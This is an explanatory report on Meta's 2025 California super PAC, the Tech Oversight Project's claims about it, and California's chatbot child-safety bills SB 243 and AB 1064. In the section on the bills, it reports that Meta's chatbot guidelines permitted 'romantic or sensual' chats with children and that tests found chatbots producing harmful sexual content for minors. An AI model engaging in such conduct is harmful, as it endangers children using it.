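# Tech Oversight California's response to Meta's California super PAC

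## Meta's California super PAC and the company's reasons for it

In August 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced a super PAC to help elect California state candidates who favour light regulation of artificial intelligence. State legislators were in the last weeks of their session and still had to decide bills on AI chatbots and children. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for large technology companies, and its Sacramento arm, Tech Oversight California, called the super PAC an attempt to intimidate those legislators. Meta said the state's rules were endangering California's lead in AI and that it wanted to elect people who would protect that lead.

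The committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (Meta) California, is a super PAC, which means it may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

### The two sides

Meta develops AI as well as running social media platforms. In 2023 it launched an assistant, Meta AI, in the United States for use in apps such as Instagram, so a state law on chatbots could apply to its own products. Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, according to *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics*, a March 2026 analysis by CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers the state's government. At that rate, the company takes in $20 million, its initial contribution to its California committee, in a little under an hour.

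The Tech Oversight Project is younger and far smaller. It launched in Washington in January 2022 to press Congress for antitrust laws aimed at the technology industry. According to Competition Policy International's *Tech Oversight Project Pushes For New Antitrust Legislation* (2022), most of its money came from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and the advocacy arm of the Economic Security Project. The latter is a nonprofit led by Chris Hughes, who co-founded Facebook and later called for its breakup. The Omidyar Network approved a further grant of $150,000 at the end of 2023.

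On its website, the group credits "everyday people" for its support. It does take small donations. According to InfluenceWatch, a site openly hostile to the group, these go through ActBlue, the payment service that Democratic campaigns use. The donations are not tax-deductible, as is usual under US law for groups that can lobby without limit.

Sacha Haworth, who runs the Project, previously worked at the Democratic Party's campaign committee for the House of Representatives and at House Majority PAC, itself a super PAC. In the Tech Oversight Project's *About Us*, Haworth calls the group's work "a David versus Goliath fight". The comparison is fair in terms of money, since Meta's first transfer to its committee was more than 130 times the size of that Omidyar grant.

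Tech Oversight California is a name under which the Tech Oversight Project does business, not a separate legal organisation, according to Digital Democracy's *Tech Oversight California*, a page in CalMatters' database of the legislature. In Idealist's *The Tech Oversight Project*, the group tells prospective recruits that it brings policy, organising and communications staff together to push for "tech accountability in Sacramento". Much of that work is ordinary lobbying. One of its lobbyists, Nichole Rocha, testified on six bills between April and June 2026, mostly before the committees that handle privacy and consumer protection, and the CalMatters database lists 21 positions on legislation for the 2025–26 session. The group accused Meta of leaning on legislators, but it was lobbying the same legislators itself, using arguments and testimony, while Meta also had campaign money.

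### How a super PAC works in California

Federal law forbids corporations to give money to candidates for Congress or the presidency. California allows corporate contributions to state candidates but caps the amount. The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), the state's campaign finance regulator, publishes the caps in *State Contribution Limits and Voluntary Expenditure Ceilings*. For 2025 and 2026, a person or company could give a candidate for the state Senate or Assembly $5,900 per election. The primary and general election count separately, so the limit over the cycle was $11,800 per candidate, a total also given in Inside Political Law's *California adopts new contribution gift limits for 2025 2026* (2025).

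In 2026 California voters filled all 80 seats in the Assembly and 20 of the 40 in the Senate. Suppose Meta had picked one candidate in each of those 100 races and given the legal maximum twice:

$5,900 × 2 elections × 100 races = $1,180,000

That is the most the company could have given directly to its preferred slate. Its first payment to the committee was about 17 times as much.

The law permits this because it treats money differently when candidates have no part in spending it. A California committee that gives to state candidates may accept only $9,800 a year from any one donor for that purpose, but the FPPC sets no limit on donations to an account that makes no such gifts. The committee then spends the money on independent expenditures, such as advertising and mail for or against a candidate, without coordinating with any candidate's campaign. Johnson and Kimelman (2026) explain in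 *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that this spending has become so important in California because the limits on gifts to candidates do not apply to it. The US Supreme Court has protected it since *Citizens United* in 2010, reasoning that a candidate who did not arrange the spending is less likely to owe a favour in return.

A super PAC also appeals to a donor because it can concentrate money that direct gifts would spread thinly. An Assembly candidate who accepts California's voluntary spending ceiling agrees to spend no more than $784,000 in the primary and $1,373,000 in the general election, or about $2.16 million in all. Meta's maximum direct contribution would cover about 0.5 per cent of that. The $20 million would match the entire spending of nine such candidates, and the committee can divide it unevenly or leave some or all of it unspent. The committee can also pay for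 attacks on a candidate, which a direct contribution can do only by helping an opponent.

In exchange, the company gives up any say in the candidate's own campaign and cannot conceal its funding. The FPPC (2026) lists Meta Platforms, Inc., the company's legal name, as the committee's top donor in its list of top donors for the November 2026 election. The list does not confirm how much Meta gave; the $20 million figure comes from CalMatters.

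CalMatters found that, in addition to funding its super PAC, Meta gave $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 sitting legislators from both parties in August 2025. The gifts to legislators totaled at most $118,000, well under one per cent of what the super PAC had received the month before.

### The launch

Meta transferred $20 million to its California super PAC in July 2025, according to CalMatters, before the public knew about the committee. Politico broke the news on 26 August, when Meta said only that it would invest tens of millions of dollars. Engadget's *Meta is launching a California super PAC* noted at the time that nobody had disclosed an exact figure. The first transfer was at the low end of the range Meta had given.

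Two Meta vice presidents for public policy, Brian Rice and Greg Maurer, were to serve as the committee's principal officers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta launches super PAC focused on AI-friendly candidates*. The executives who argued Meta's position on legislation would therefore also direct the committee's election spending. Campaign finance experts told The Verge, according to Gizmodo's *Zuckerberg gets a personal political piggy bank with Meta super PAC*, that many corporations had donated to super PACs but that it was exceedingly rare for one to create its own, especially when one person controls the company, as Mark Zuckerberg does Meta. In Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*, Meta likened the committee to the political efforts of Airbnb, Uber and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

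That same week, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, backed the launch of Leading the Future, a separate network of pro-AI super PACs that already had more than $100 million. That was at least five times Meta's opening sum, and it came from several donors, whereas Meta's committee had one main source of money. Because legislators learned of both efforts within days of each other that August, any nervousness that followed would be hard to attribute to Meta alone.

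### Meta's case

Rice told the Washington Examiner that California is home to many of the world's leading AI companies, so what happens there affects growth, jobs and competitiveness across the country. Rice argued that rules made in Sacramento could "stifle innovation, block AI progress" and cost the state its lead in technology, and said Meta would respond by "backing candidates regardless of party who recognize California's vital role in AI development". In a statement to Fox Business, the company also cited competition with China and said it wanted candidates who support AI progress, American leadership in technology, and letting parents decide how to keep their children safe online.

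Hardly anyone disputes the technology industry's importance to California's economy. A study by the California Foundation for Commerce and Education credited the industry with nearly $1 trillion of the state's output in 2022, about 30 per cent of the total. Governor Gavin Newsom, who would sign or veto the 2025 bills, has boasted that California houses over half of the world's top AI companies, but he concluded from this that the state has a particular duty to make AI safe.

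The claim about stifling is harder to establish, and its main support is the number of bills and laws. The National Conference of State Legislatures, a nonpartisan body that tracks state lawmaking, found more than 50 bills related to AI in California in 2025, and the state had already enacted 42 AI laws between 2015 and 2024, more than any other. That is a lot of work for a company's lawyers, and a legislature that produces so many bills may well produce some bad ones. But a bill "related to AI" can be strict or trivial, and many bills never become law. California's AI industry also grew to the size that Rice was praising during the years when the 42 laws were enacted, and the number of laws doesn't show whether it would have grown faster without them. Newsom's office told the Fox Business reporter that growth and "appropriate guardrails" go together.

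The promise to ignore party labels appears sincere from the early record, since the gifts of August 2025 went to both Democrats and Republicans. Giving to both parties also made practical sense, because Democrats hold a supermajority in the California legislature and a committee that backed only Republicans would have had little influence on what passes.

Meta's proposal for parents, set out on its political engagement page, is legislation that would make app stores verify a user's age and get a parent's approval before a child downloads an app. Parents would have the convenience of approving or refusing downloads in one place. The work of checking would fall mainly on Apple and Google, which run the large app stores. The chatbot bills then before the legislature, by contrast, put duties on the companies that operate the chatbots, potentially including Meta. Meta therefore has an interest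 in who must build the safeguards, and agreeing that parents should be in charge does not settle that question.

Conflicts between state laws are a stronger argument for the committee's cause than the number of bills, and this argument does not depend on Meta's interests. A developer usually trains one model and offers it nationwide. If California and New York define the same product differently, or require different warnings and reports, the developer has to maintain separate versions or follow the strictest rule in every state. If it follows the strictest rule, one state's legislature ends up governing people who never voted for it. The legal work also costs much the same whatever the size of the firm, so it burdens a start-up more than a large company. Definitions can differ even within one state, as they did in California's two main chatbot bills of 2025, SB 243 and AB 1064. Each defined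 a companion chatbot in its own way, roughly as an AI system that sustains human-like conversation to meet a user's social needs. Meta makes a version of this argument about laws for teenagers, which it calls a "patchwork".

This argument supports a single national standard better than it supports Meta's California committee. Friendlier legislators in Sacramento might pass fewer rules, but they could not make California's rules match those of other states. Only Congress can do that, and CalMatters cites gridlock there as one reason states like California are taking up the question. Meta is also among the firms best able to bear the cost of complying. In September 2025, it announced a second super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, for state races across the country. In Engadget's *Meta to launch national super PAC against AI regulation*, Rice called state lawmakers "uniquely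 positioned" to keep America ahead in technology. Rice did not argue at the time that states should leave AI to Washington.

The company's later explanations are broader than the first. When asked about its spending for the March 2026 analysis, Meta told CalMatters that the money would help elect candidates of any party who "support and defend the American tech industry", a statement that, unlike the first, did not mention AI. An earlier version of Meta's political engagement page called the California committee and its national counterpart "newly formed" and gave their purpose as electing state candidates aligned with "Meta's policy priorities". By August 2026 the page listed four such organisations and gave the same purpose. This is the plainest account the company has given, and it fits a committee with Meta's name in its title better than the language about California's economy does.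 The same page calls for "smart regulation" of AI, so the stated purpose does not imply opposition to all regulation, but the page does not specify which rules would qualify.

Meta also pledges there that it makes no campaign contributions expecting something in return. Spending to elect people who already agree with the company is consistent with that pledge. But the pledge covers contributions, and a super PAC's independent expenditures are not contributions to a candidate.

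## What Tech Oversight said about the super PAC

The Tech Oversight Project attacked Meta's committee in its newsletters, in an interview and at a news conference, starting in early September 2025. The recorded statements come from Sacha Haworth, as executive director of the national organisation, or from the newsletters' unsigned text. None went out under the name Tech Oversight California, although the group was using that name at the time. *Google's Slap on the Wrist, New Meta Whistleblowers Make Waves*, the newsletter of 9 September, gives Haworth's title as executive director of Tech Oversight California, but the subject there is AB 1064, the bill to restrict companion chatbots for minors. Tech Oversight California is only a trading name of the Tech Oversight Project, so Haworth was speaking for the same organisation under either title.

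### The statements in order

Politico reported Meta's plans on 26 August 2025. The group's earliest recorded reaction came about a week later in an issue of its weekly newsletter, The Dispatch, titled *OpenAI Sued for Wrongful Death, AI Super PAC Launched*. Haworth discussed Meta's committee and Leading the Future together, accusing the companies of "intimidation tactics". "This is Big Tech saying to Congress: we own you," Haworth said, adding that "the only policy they want is no policy at all". The line about Congress fits Leading the Future, which works on federal races, better than the committee Meta set up for state races.

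The fullest version of the argument appeared in The Verge on 16 September, in Nguyen's (2025) *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals*. Haworth said that legislators had learned of two new super PACs "coming after them" just as their session was ending, and that this "was designed for maximum intimidation". Later that month, on the day Meta announced its second super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, Haworth held a news conference to urge Governor Newsom to sign AB 1064 and asked, "How many Super PACs does one industry need?" Wolffe quoted the remark in The Sacramento Bee, in *Calif. Gov. Gavin Newsom faces tidal wave of tech money*.

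On 30 September, in *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*, the group called Meta's California committee Mark Zuckerberg's "personal campaign ATM" and said the industry's goal was "zero regulation – at any level of government". After Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October, the group responded in *Big Tech Buying Influence, Threatening Nonprofits, and … Summoning the Antichrist?*. It listed both of Meta's super PACs in an "anti-kids war chest" and promised to make it impossible for the industry "to buy another veto".

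Two newsletters in February 2026 discussed the $65 million that Meta had by then set aside for state elections. In the later one, *Zuck in the Hot Seat, Meta's $65M Election Play*, Haworth called the spending an escalation from lobbying to openly influencing elections and said that a company with its business model at stake will "stop worrying about optics and start buying outcomes". In April the Tech Oversight Project criticised California Leads, a separate committee that gets most of its money from Meta and Google, for spending $2.4 million on legislative races in four days.

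The group's *News & Updates* lists no formal press releases about Meta's super PACs for the ten weeks from 10 September 2025. The super PAC releases in the Tech Oversight Project's *A.I* listing for the first half of 2026 are about a different super PAC, Leading the Future.

Tech Oversight makes four claims in its statements: that Meta timed the launch to frighten legislators, that it can punish a legislator by funding a rival's campaign, that Zuckerberg is spending company money on personal political choices, and that the industry wants no regulation at all. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

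### Timing

Meta's plans became public less than three weeks before the session ended, with votes on the chatbot bills still to come. The governor then had about a month to act on whatever passed. CCIA's *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025), a statement by a trade group to which Meta belongs, gives the deadline as 12 October, while Wolffe gives it as midnight on 13 October. Haworth was therefore right about the timing. Haworth also told Nguyen that those weeks matter because company lobbyists were meeting legislators several times a day, and the legislators now knew that one of those companies had money ready for the next election.

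Whether Meta designed it that way is harder to say. It had transferred the first $20 million in July, so it had decided on the committee before the final rush, and a company that wants to influence a June primary has good reason to start the summer before. The early transfer doesn't clear Meta, since the bills were already moving through the legislature in July and the company could still have chosen its moment to go public. But it was Politico that broke the story. Nguyen writes that Meta had "quietly filed" to create the committee, whereas Leading the Future put out a press release, and a quiet filing is an odd way to frighten people. (Meta did confirm the plan the same day, so the news can't have caught it entirely unprepared.)

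Haworth treats the two launches as a single act of intimidation, but also told Nguyen that Meta probably hadn't been "invited to the other AI party". If the two groups were not working together, nobody planned for them to launch in the same week. Leading the Future also had a much wider scope. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support friendly candidates of both parties at national and state level, with the 2026 midterms in mind.

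Nguyen wrote that the timing "was not lost on Sacramento's lawmakers" but quoted only Haworth, not a lawmaker, to support this. The legislature went on to pass both chatbot bills, and the Tech Oversight Project wrote in October that the session had shown organised pressure could "beat industry scare tactics". Industry pressure may still have weakened bills without defeating them. Haworth's group withdrew its support for SB 243, the other chatbot bill, after late changes that it attributed to industry. But companies were lobbying on these bills before anyone knew of the super PAC, and nothing in the record separates the super PAC's effect from that of the lobbying.

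Haworth thought the message might also be meant for Newsom, because governors of California tend to have "larger ambitions". Term limits barred Newsom from running for governor again in 2026, and a state committee could do little to a politician who was not seeking state office. But Meta could pay for a federal super PAC if he ran for president in 2028, which is a real but remote concern for an ambitious governor.

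The American Technology Excellence Project was announced in the middle of the signing period, which gives some further support to the suspicion about timing. The Tech Oversight Project went further and wrote that Meta intended this second super PAC "explicitly to target bills like these". Meta had not said so explicitly, and its spokesperson, Rachel Holland, would not tell Wolffe whether the company opposed any of the bills on Newsom's desk. She said only that states had proposed many poorly written bills.

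### Paying for a lawmaker's opponent

Haworth's description of how the money works is better supported. Haworth told Nguyen that the threat was a technology company paying "to help your opponent win", and that nobody in Sacramento feared advertisements praising Facebook.

The precedent is Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies funded for the 2024 elections. The companies pooled their money early and paid for advertising to defeat candidates they considered hostile, including Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the US Senate in California, and Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. According to the Tech Oversight Project, the advertisements never mentioned crypto because voters weren't enthusiastic about the industry's cause. Attacking a candidate's character or record on another subject serves the same purpose. Porter and Brown both lost, and their defeats could discourage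 other politicians from opposing the industry even if it spent nothing against them.

It is unclear how much the money contributed to those defeats. Porter came a distant third in the primary, and Brown was a Democrat in a state that Donald Trump won comfortably. The money may still deter politicians, who only have to believe that it could be decisive. The Tech Oversight Project also gave varying figures for Fairshake's money. It put the amount at more than $130 million in early September 2025, at $260 million at the end of that month, and at $132 million in *New Smoking Gun Meta Docs, the AI Super PAC Preemption Machine* in December. The largest figure is probably what Fairshake raised, and the smaller ones what it spent on races.

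The argument applies to Meta even with a modest budget. The first $20 million would not pay for a serious campaign against each of the legislature's 120 members. But members who don't know which races the committee will choose have to consider that theirs could be one of them, so the same money can worry many members at once, even before the committee spends it. The worry would be weaker in the Senate, where half the members did not face an election in 2026.

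It also makes the claim hard to test. If deterrence worked completely, Meta would have little reason to attack any legislators, so an absence of attack ads would not refute Haworth. Better evidence would be a legislator who said they had changed a vote or dropped a bill because of the super PAC, but the group's statements don't mention one.

Leading the Future also has closer ties to Fairshake than Meta does. In a June 2026 release, the Tech Oversight Project pointed out that Josh Vlasto, who helped lead Fairshake, was running Leading the Future. By November 2025, Leading the Future had publicly named its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Meta named no targets when it launched its committee and spoke only of backing candidates. Its operation came to resemble Fairshake's in one respect when it set up separate super PACs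 for Republicans and Democrats in February 2026. Fairshake had also worked through affiliates that each supported one party.

Haworth overstated the sums. In the Verge interview, Haworth spoke of a technology company giving "hundreds of millions of dollars" to a legislator's opponent. In the newsletter of 10 February 2026, *Social Media's Reckoning; AI Super PACs and Epstein Files Overlap*, Haworth said that technology giants were forming California super PACs and pledging hundreds of millions to defeat lawmakers. Meta had pledged tens of millions to elect candidates, which in a two-person race is much the same as defeating their opponents.

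### Zuckerberg's control and the company's money

The "personal campaign ATM" line draws on Rick Hasen, a professor of election law at UCLA, whom Nguyen interviewed for the same article. Zuckerberg controls Meta without owning most of it because he holds a class of shares with extra votes. Hasen said the super PAC lets Zuckerberg "spend the company's money on his political choices", which no single person could do at Google. Elon Musk spent more than $235 million of his own money on the 2024 elections, whereas Meta's other shareholders bear most of the cost of Zuckerberg's choices and cannot outvote him.

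Saurav Ghosh, who works on federal campaign finance reform at the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit, told Nguyen that Meta is free to add partners but would then give up the control it has as the only funder. The crypto companies often disagreed about whom to support. A sole funder avoids these disagreements and can also favour policies that hurt its competitors. A coalition that included Apple and Google, for example, could hardly campaign for Meta's app store proposal.

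But that is a commercial reason, and it would apply whoever controlled Meta. Airbnb set up a super PAC for New York's 2025 mayoral election, and Uber has several, including one in California. Uber has no controlling shareholder, so a company can want its own super PAC without having one. Nguyen replies that neither company had anything like Meta's wealth or so many rivals in the same field. Those differences make Meta's committee more powerful without making it any more a personal project of the company's controlling shareholder.

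Meta denies any personal element, and its policy is that executives' political preferences do not influence the company's contributions. The head of global policy oversees corporate political activity, and a committee of independent directors oversees the contributions policy. These rules are internal, and Meta's controlling shareholder can replace the board. Hasen's point was that if Zuckerberg did not want a super PAC, Meta would not have one.

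Hasen's analysis supports the claim that Zuckerberg could direct the money or stop it. It does not show that the committee serves his private politics rather than Meta's business, and Meta's announced aims all fit the business. Spending on something far from technology would be better evidence that it serves his politics. Hasen said that Meta could use the committee for other purposes, but that this didn't mean Zuckerberg had chosen to do so. Nguyen raised the governor's race and ballot measures as possibilities. Zuckerberg has funded causes beyond Meta's immediate products before, notably through FWD.us, an immigration reform group founded more than ten years earlier that also had other technology donors.

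"Dark money" is the wrong term for Meta's spending because the source of the money is public, whoever directs it. The term normally means political spending by groups that do not disclose their donors. The Tech Oversight Project wrote of "dark-money PACs" in its first newsletter on the subject, and it used the term again on 10 February 2026, directly after mentioning Meta's $65 million. But the state regulator names Meta as the committee's top donor, and Meta publishes reports of its own contributions. The February newsletter also lists individual donations to other AI super PACs, including $25 million from Greg Brockman and his wife, which the group could do only because they were on record. A super PAC can hide its backers by taking money from a nonprofit that keeps its donors secret, but Meta paid its California committee directly.

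The Tech Oversight Project also got the total wrong in its later February newsletter, where it wrote that Meta was putting in "an additional $65 million" and had seeded "four new super PACs". According to the New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta Begins $65 Million Election Push To Advance AI Agenda*, $65 million was the combined starting budget of all four, and two of them, including the California committee, already existed, so a reader of the newsletter would count the California money twice.

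### "No policy at all"

For months, the group repeated its claim about what the industry wanted, which it first described as "no policy at all" and "zero regulation". Haworth later told Rolling Stone that the AI industry wanted "zero laws, zero accountability", and the Tech Oversight Project reprinted the remark in December 2025.

This is not literally true of Meta, which campaigns for a law on app stores and says it supports "smart regulation" of AI. But neither position shows that Meta would accept any particular rule for its own AI products. Holland also did not tell Wolffe which state bills were badly written.

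The claim is easier to defend if it is about the practical result rather than what the companies secretly want. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. The Tech Oversight Project attributes support for the idea to the same companies and executives who were now funding super PACs. Nguyen reported that the industry agreed there should be a national AI law, but also that Congress was very unlikely to pass one soon. If states are barred from legislating and Congress passes nothing, AI companies face almost no rules written specifically for AI, even if they all sincerely favour a federal law. This argument fits Meta's California committee less well, since electing sympathetic legislators in Sacramento would produce milder state laws rather than a ban on them.

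Demand Progress, an advocacy group that had campaigned against the moratorium, made a narrower accusation on the day the story broke. In *Meta Launching Pro-AI PAC After Letting Bots Flirt with Kids* (2025), the group's policy director, Emily Peterson-Cassin, connected the committee with a Reuters report that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Peterson-Cassin argued that technology companies were now spending millions on candidates who would let them continue. Demand Progress made the same connection in its February 2026 response to the $65 million.

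This gives Meta a specific motive, which Haworth's remarks about the super PAC mostly leave out. Meta had a product that the pending bills might restrict, and an embarrassing document about how that product treated children. The argument also does not depend on the launch date. Peterson-Cassin made the case less clear by including the death of a teenager who had used OpenAI's ChatGPT, and by treating "Big Tech" as a single actor. The motive also does not prove why Meta created the super PAC, since the company had wider reasons to want friendly legislators in the state where it has its headquarters. But readers can check the accusation against what the bills would have required of Meta's chatbots.

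## The chatbot and child-safety bills at stake

The Reuters report on Meta's internal chatbot guidelines appeared on 14 August 2025, twelve days before Politico broke the news of the super PAC. The guidelines allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to generate false medical information, according to the Reuters story as published in Dawn, *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). They applied to Meta AI and to the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta confirmed the document was authentic and said it had changed the passages on children after Reuters asked about them, according to Computing's *Meta's AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*.

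In that reply, Meta concedes the main point, that the rules existed and it changed them only when a reporter called. But the rules don't show how chatbots actually behaved. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, told legislators that in its own tests Meta AI, Character.AI and other chatbots "easily produce harmful sexual content". Those tests are evidence of behaviour, although the group wanted its bill to pass.

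On 26 August, the same day as the Politico story, the New York Times reported on Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Lecher's CalMatters guide to the bills, *Regulate AI chatbots*, lists both Raine's case and Meta's guidelines among the reasons legislators were under pressure to act.

### What the two bills required

SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in California, and it protects adults as well as children. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition depends on what a system can do rather than what its maker calls it, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) expect in *Adam's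 Law* that it will cover some general-purpose chatbots. Meta AI could well be one of them. Customer service bots, certain video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants are exempt.

Under SB 243, an operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also publish and follow a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis line. From July 2027, it must report the number of these referrals each year. For users the operator knows to be minors, the bill as signed added "reasonable measures" against some sexual content and a reminder every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed SB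 243 a year later.

AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, applied only to users under 18. Instead of setting rules for running a chatbot, it prohibited offering one to a child at all unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the list:

- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
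- offering therapy without a professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or desires ahead of accuracy or safety
- optimising for engagement at the expense of these safeguards

The bill also defined a companion chatbot differently. It covered a system only if it remembered users in order to personalise its replies, asked them emotional questions without prompting, and kept up a dialogue about personal matters. The Attorney General could seek civil penalties, and a child who suffered actual harm could sue.

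AB 1064 would have covered more of the conduct that Meta's document permitted than SB 243. SB 243's rule on sexual content applied to explicit images and to chatbots that directly told a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct, and a "romantic or sensual" text conversation could involve neither. AB 1064 covered erotic interactions in any form, though perhaps not a chatbot that was merely romantic. Demand Progress's accusation that Meta wanted legislators who would let it continue therefore fits AB 1064 much better than SB 243.

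### How SB 243 lost its supporters

Amendments on 4 September 2025 weakened Padilla's bill by removing independent audits and leaving companies to report on themselves. According to the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), the same amendments exempted smart speakers and video games and dropped the reminders every three hours for users the operator did not know were minors.

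In the letter withdrawing its support, the Tech Oversight Project objected to the exemptions, the loss of the audits, and the wait until July 2027 for reporting. It also objected to the weaker protections for minors, which applied only if the operator had "actual knowledge" of a user's age. It wrote that what remained was "little more than value signaling". Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, for the news site Tech Policy Press, that Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics also withdrew their support. The pediatricians warned that the bill could mislead parents into thinking their children were safe.

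The complaint about age was weaker than the rest. AB 1064, which Tech Oversight preferred, used the same actual-knowledge standard until January 2027, after which it required operators to reasonably determine that a user was not a child. The group's complaint about audits is supported by TechNet, a trade association that opposed both bills. TechNet told legislators in 2026 that the audit requirement had been removed from SB 243 "following industry engagement", so industry pressure did weaken the bill at least on that point.

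Two people with knowledge of the talks told Lima-Strong that Governor Newsom's staff had also consulted on the amendments. Padilla defended the compromise, arguing that a bill protects nobody unless the legislature passes it and the governor signs it. CCIA had opposed SB 243 but supported it after the changes.

Tech Oversight California's recorded position on AB 1064 is support. It also supported SB 243 but later withdrew that support, which is not the same as formally opposing the bill. Common Sense Media's *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025) lists the group among AB 1064's backers and quotes Haworth telling legislators they "must act now". In August, the group had also co-hosted a panel where Bauer-Kahan appeared with Jennifer Siebel Newsom, the governor's wife, who called regulation in this area essential.

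### SB 53 and age signals

SB 53, another law from that session, by Senator Scott Wiener, requires large AI developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents. Newsom signed it in September, and the Tech Oversight Project's *CA*, a newsletter on the session's results, counted it as a victory that "holds Big Tech CEOs responsible for their products". That is a generous description of publication and reporting duties that fall on companies rather than their CEOs. A week later the group accused OpenAI of intimidation because it had subpoenaed the general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit, for communications about SB 53. OpenAI called the subpoena a standard step in its lawsuit with Elon Musk.

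AB 1043, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, is the law closest to what Meta had asked for. From 2027, operating systems must collect a user's age when someone sets up an account, and they and the app stores must pass an age bracket to developers. Much of the work falls on Apple and Google, as it would under Meta's proposal. Google praised the bill as a "thoughtful approach", according to PYMNTS's *California Tops States for AI and Social Platforms Accountability Rules*. It is unclear whether Meta formally supported it. The law also has a drawback for Meta, because a developer that receives the age bracket is legally considered to know the user's age range and can no longer claim otherwise.

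### The lobbying

Tech Oversight California's best-known figure from the session is $2.5 million. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) attributed it to the group and described it as what technology companies and their coalitions had spent in six months lobbying against a set of AI bills. The Tech Oversight Project claimed more broadly in its newsletter that the industry had put at least that much "into Sacramento lobbying" in the first half of the year. By that wording, the total includes lobbying on any subject and is not broken down by bill. It also stops in June, before the Reuters report and before the public knew about the super PAC. The figure is a fair indication of the industry's presence in Sacramento, but it does not show how much the industry spent to defeat AB 1064.

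Lima-Strong's review of state filings for the same six months is more specific. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group with funding from Google, Apple and Amazon, and TechNet each registered nearly $200,000. CCIA spent $60,000, and the American Innovators Network, a start-up coalition led by Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, spent $40,000. Together that is about $500,000, a fifth of Tech Oversight's total, and all four were working on many other bills besides these two. On the other side, Common Sense Media registered more than $94,000 and Tech Oversight California $1,500. (The last figure covers only registered lobbying and leaves out the group's newsletters and press work.)

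TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on Facebook and Instagram ads expressly against AB 1064. The American Innovators Network bought more than 90 ads for over $50,000. The Tech Oversight Project wrote that these ads portrayed AB 1064 as an education ban, but Lima-Strong found that only a little over two dozen of them targeted the bill. Dozens more attacked a different bill by Bauer-Kahan.

Meta's own name is hard to find in the record on these bills. The newsletter reports that Meta spent $13.8 million on lobbying and had 86 lobbyists in the first half of 2025, but doesn't specify where. That sum is more than five times the newsletter's figure for the whole industry in Sacramento, so most of it must have been spent elsewhere, presumably in Washington. The letter asking Newsom to veto AB 1064 came from CCIA on behalf of itself, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other associations.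 Meta belongs to both CCIA and TechNet, and a company can let its associations make an unpopular argument for it. But both have other members, including OpenAI and Anthropic at TechNet, and the two associations disagreed about SB 243. Their letters are decent evidence that Meta was content to see AB 1064 fail, but they don't show what it thought of SB 243.

### The veto

The legislature passed both bills in September by wide margins. On 13 October 2025, Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. In his veto message he called the behaviour the bill addressed "abhorrent" but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He argued that young people had to learn to use AI safely and could not do that if the law kept them away from it. He promised to work with legislators on another bill in 2026.

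The industry had been making much the same argument. A language model can produce almost any text, so an operator can make harmful replies rare but can hardly show that its chatbot is "not foreseeably capable" of one. CCIA's coalition gave the example of a teenager who asks for weight-loss tips. The answer might help most people but encourage an eating disorder in a few, and the chatbot cannot identify those few unless they mention the disorder. The rule against validating beliefs over facts raised a similar problem, since it might require a chatbot to tell a seven-year-old the truth about Santa Claus. A company facing lawsuits over such questions might exclude everyone under 18, and students would lose its help with tutoring, translation and language practice.

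CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025) added that the definition was so vague that it would cover ordinary chatbots, most of which remember earlier messages and will discuss personal matters. The bill did not define an "emotion-based" question. CCIA also argued on free speech grounds that cutting teenagers off from AI-generated text was no more permissible than California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, which the US Supreme Court struck down in 2011. Operators would also have to check ages, which means collecting personal data from everyone.

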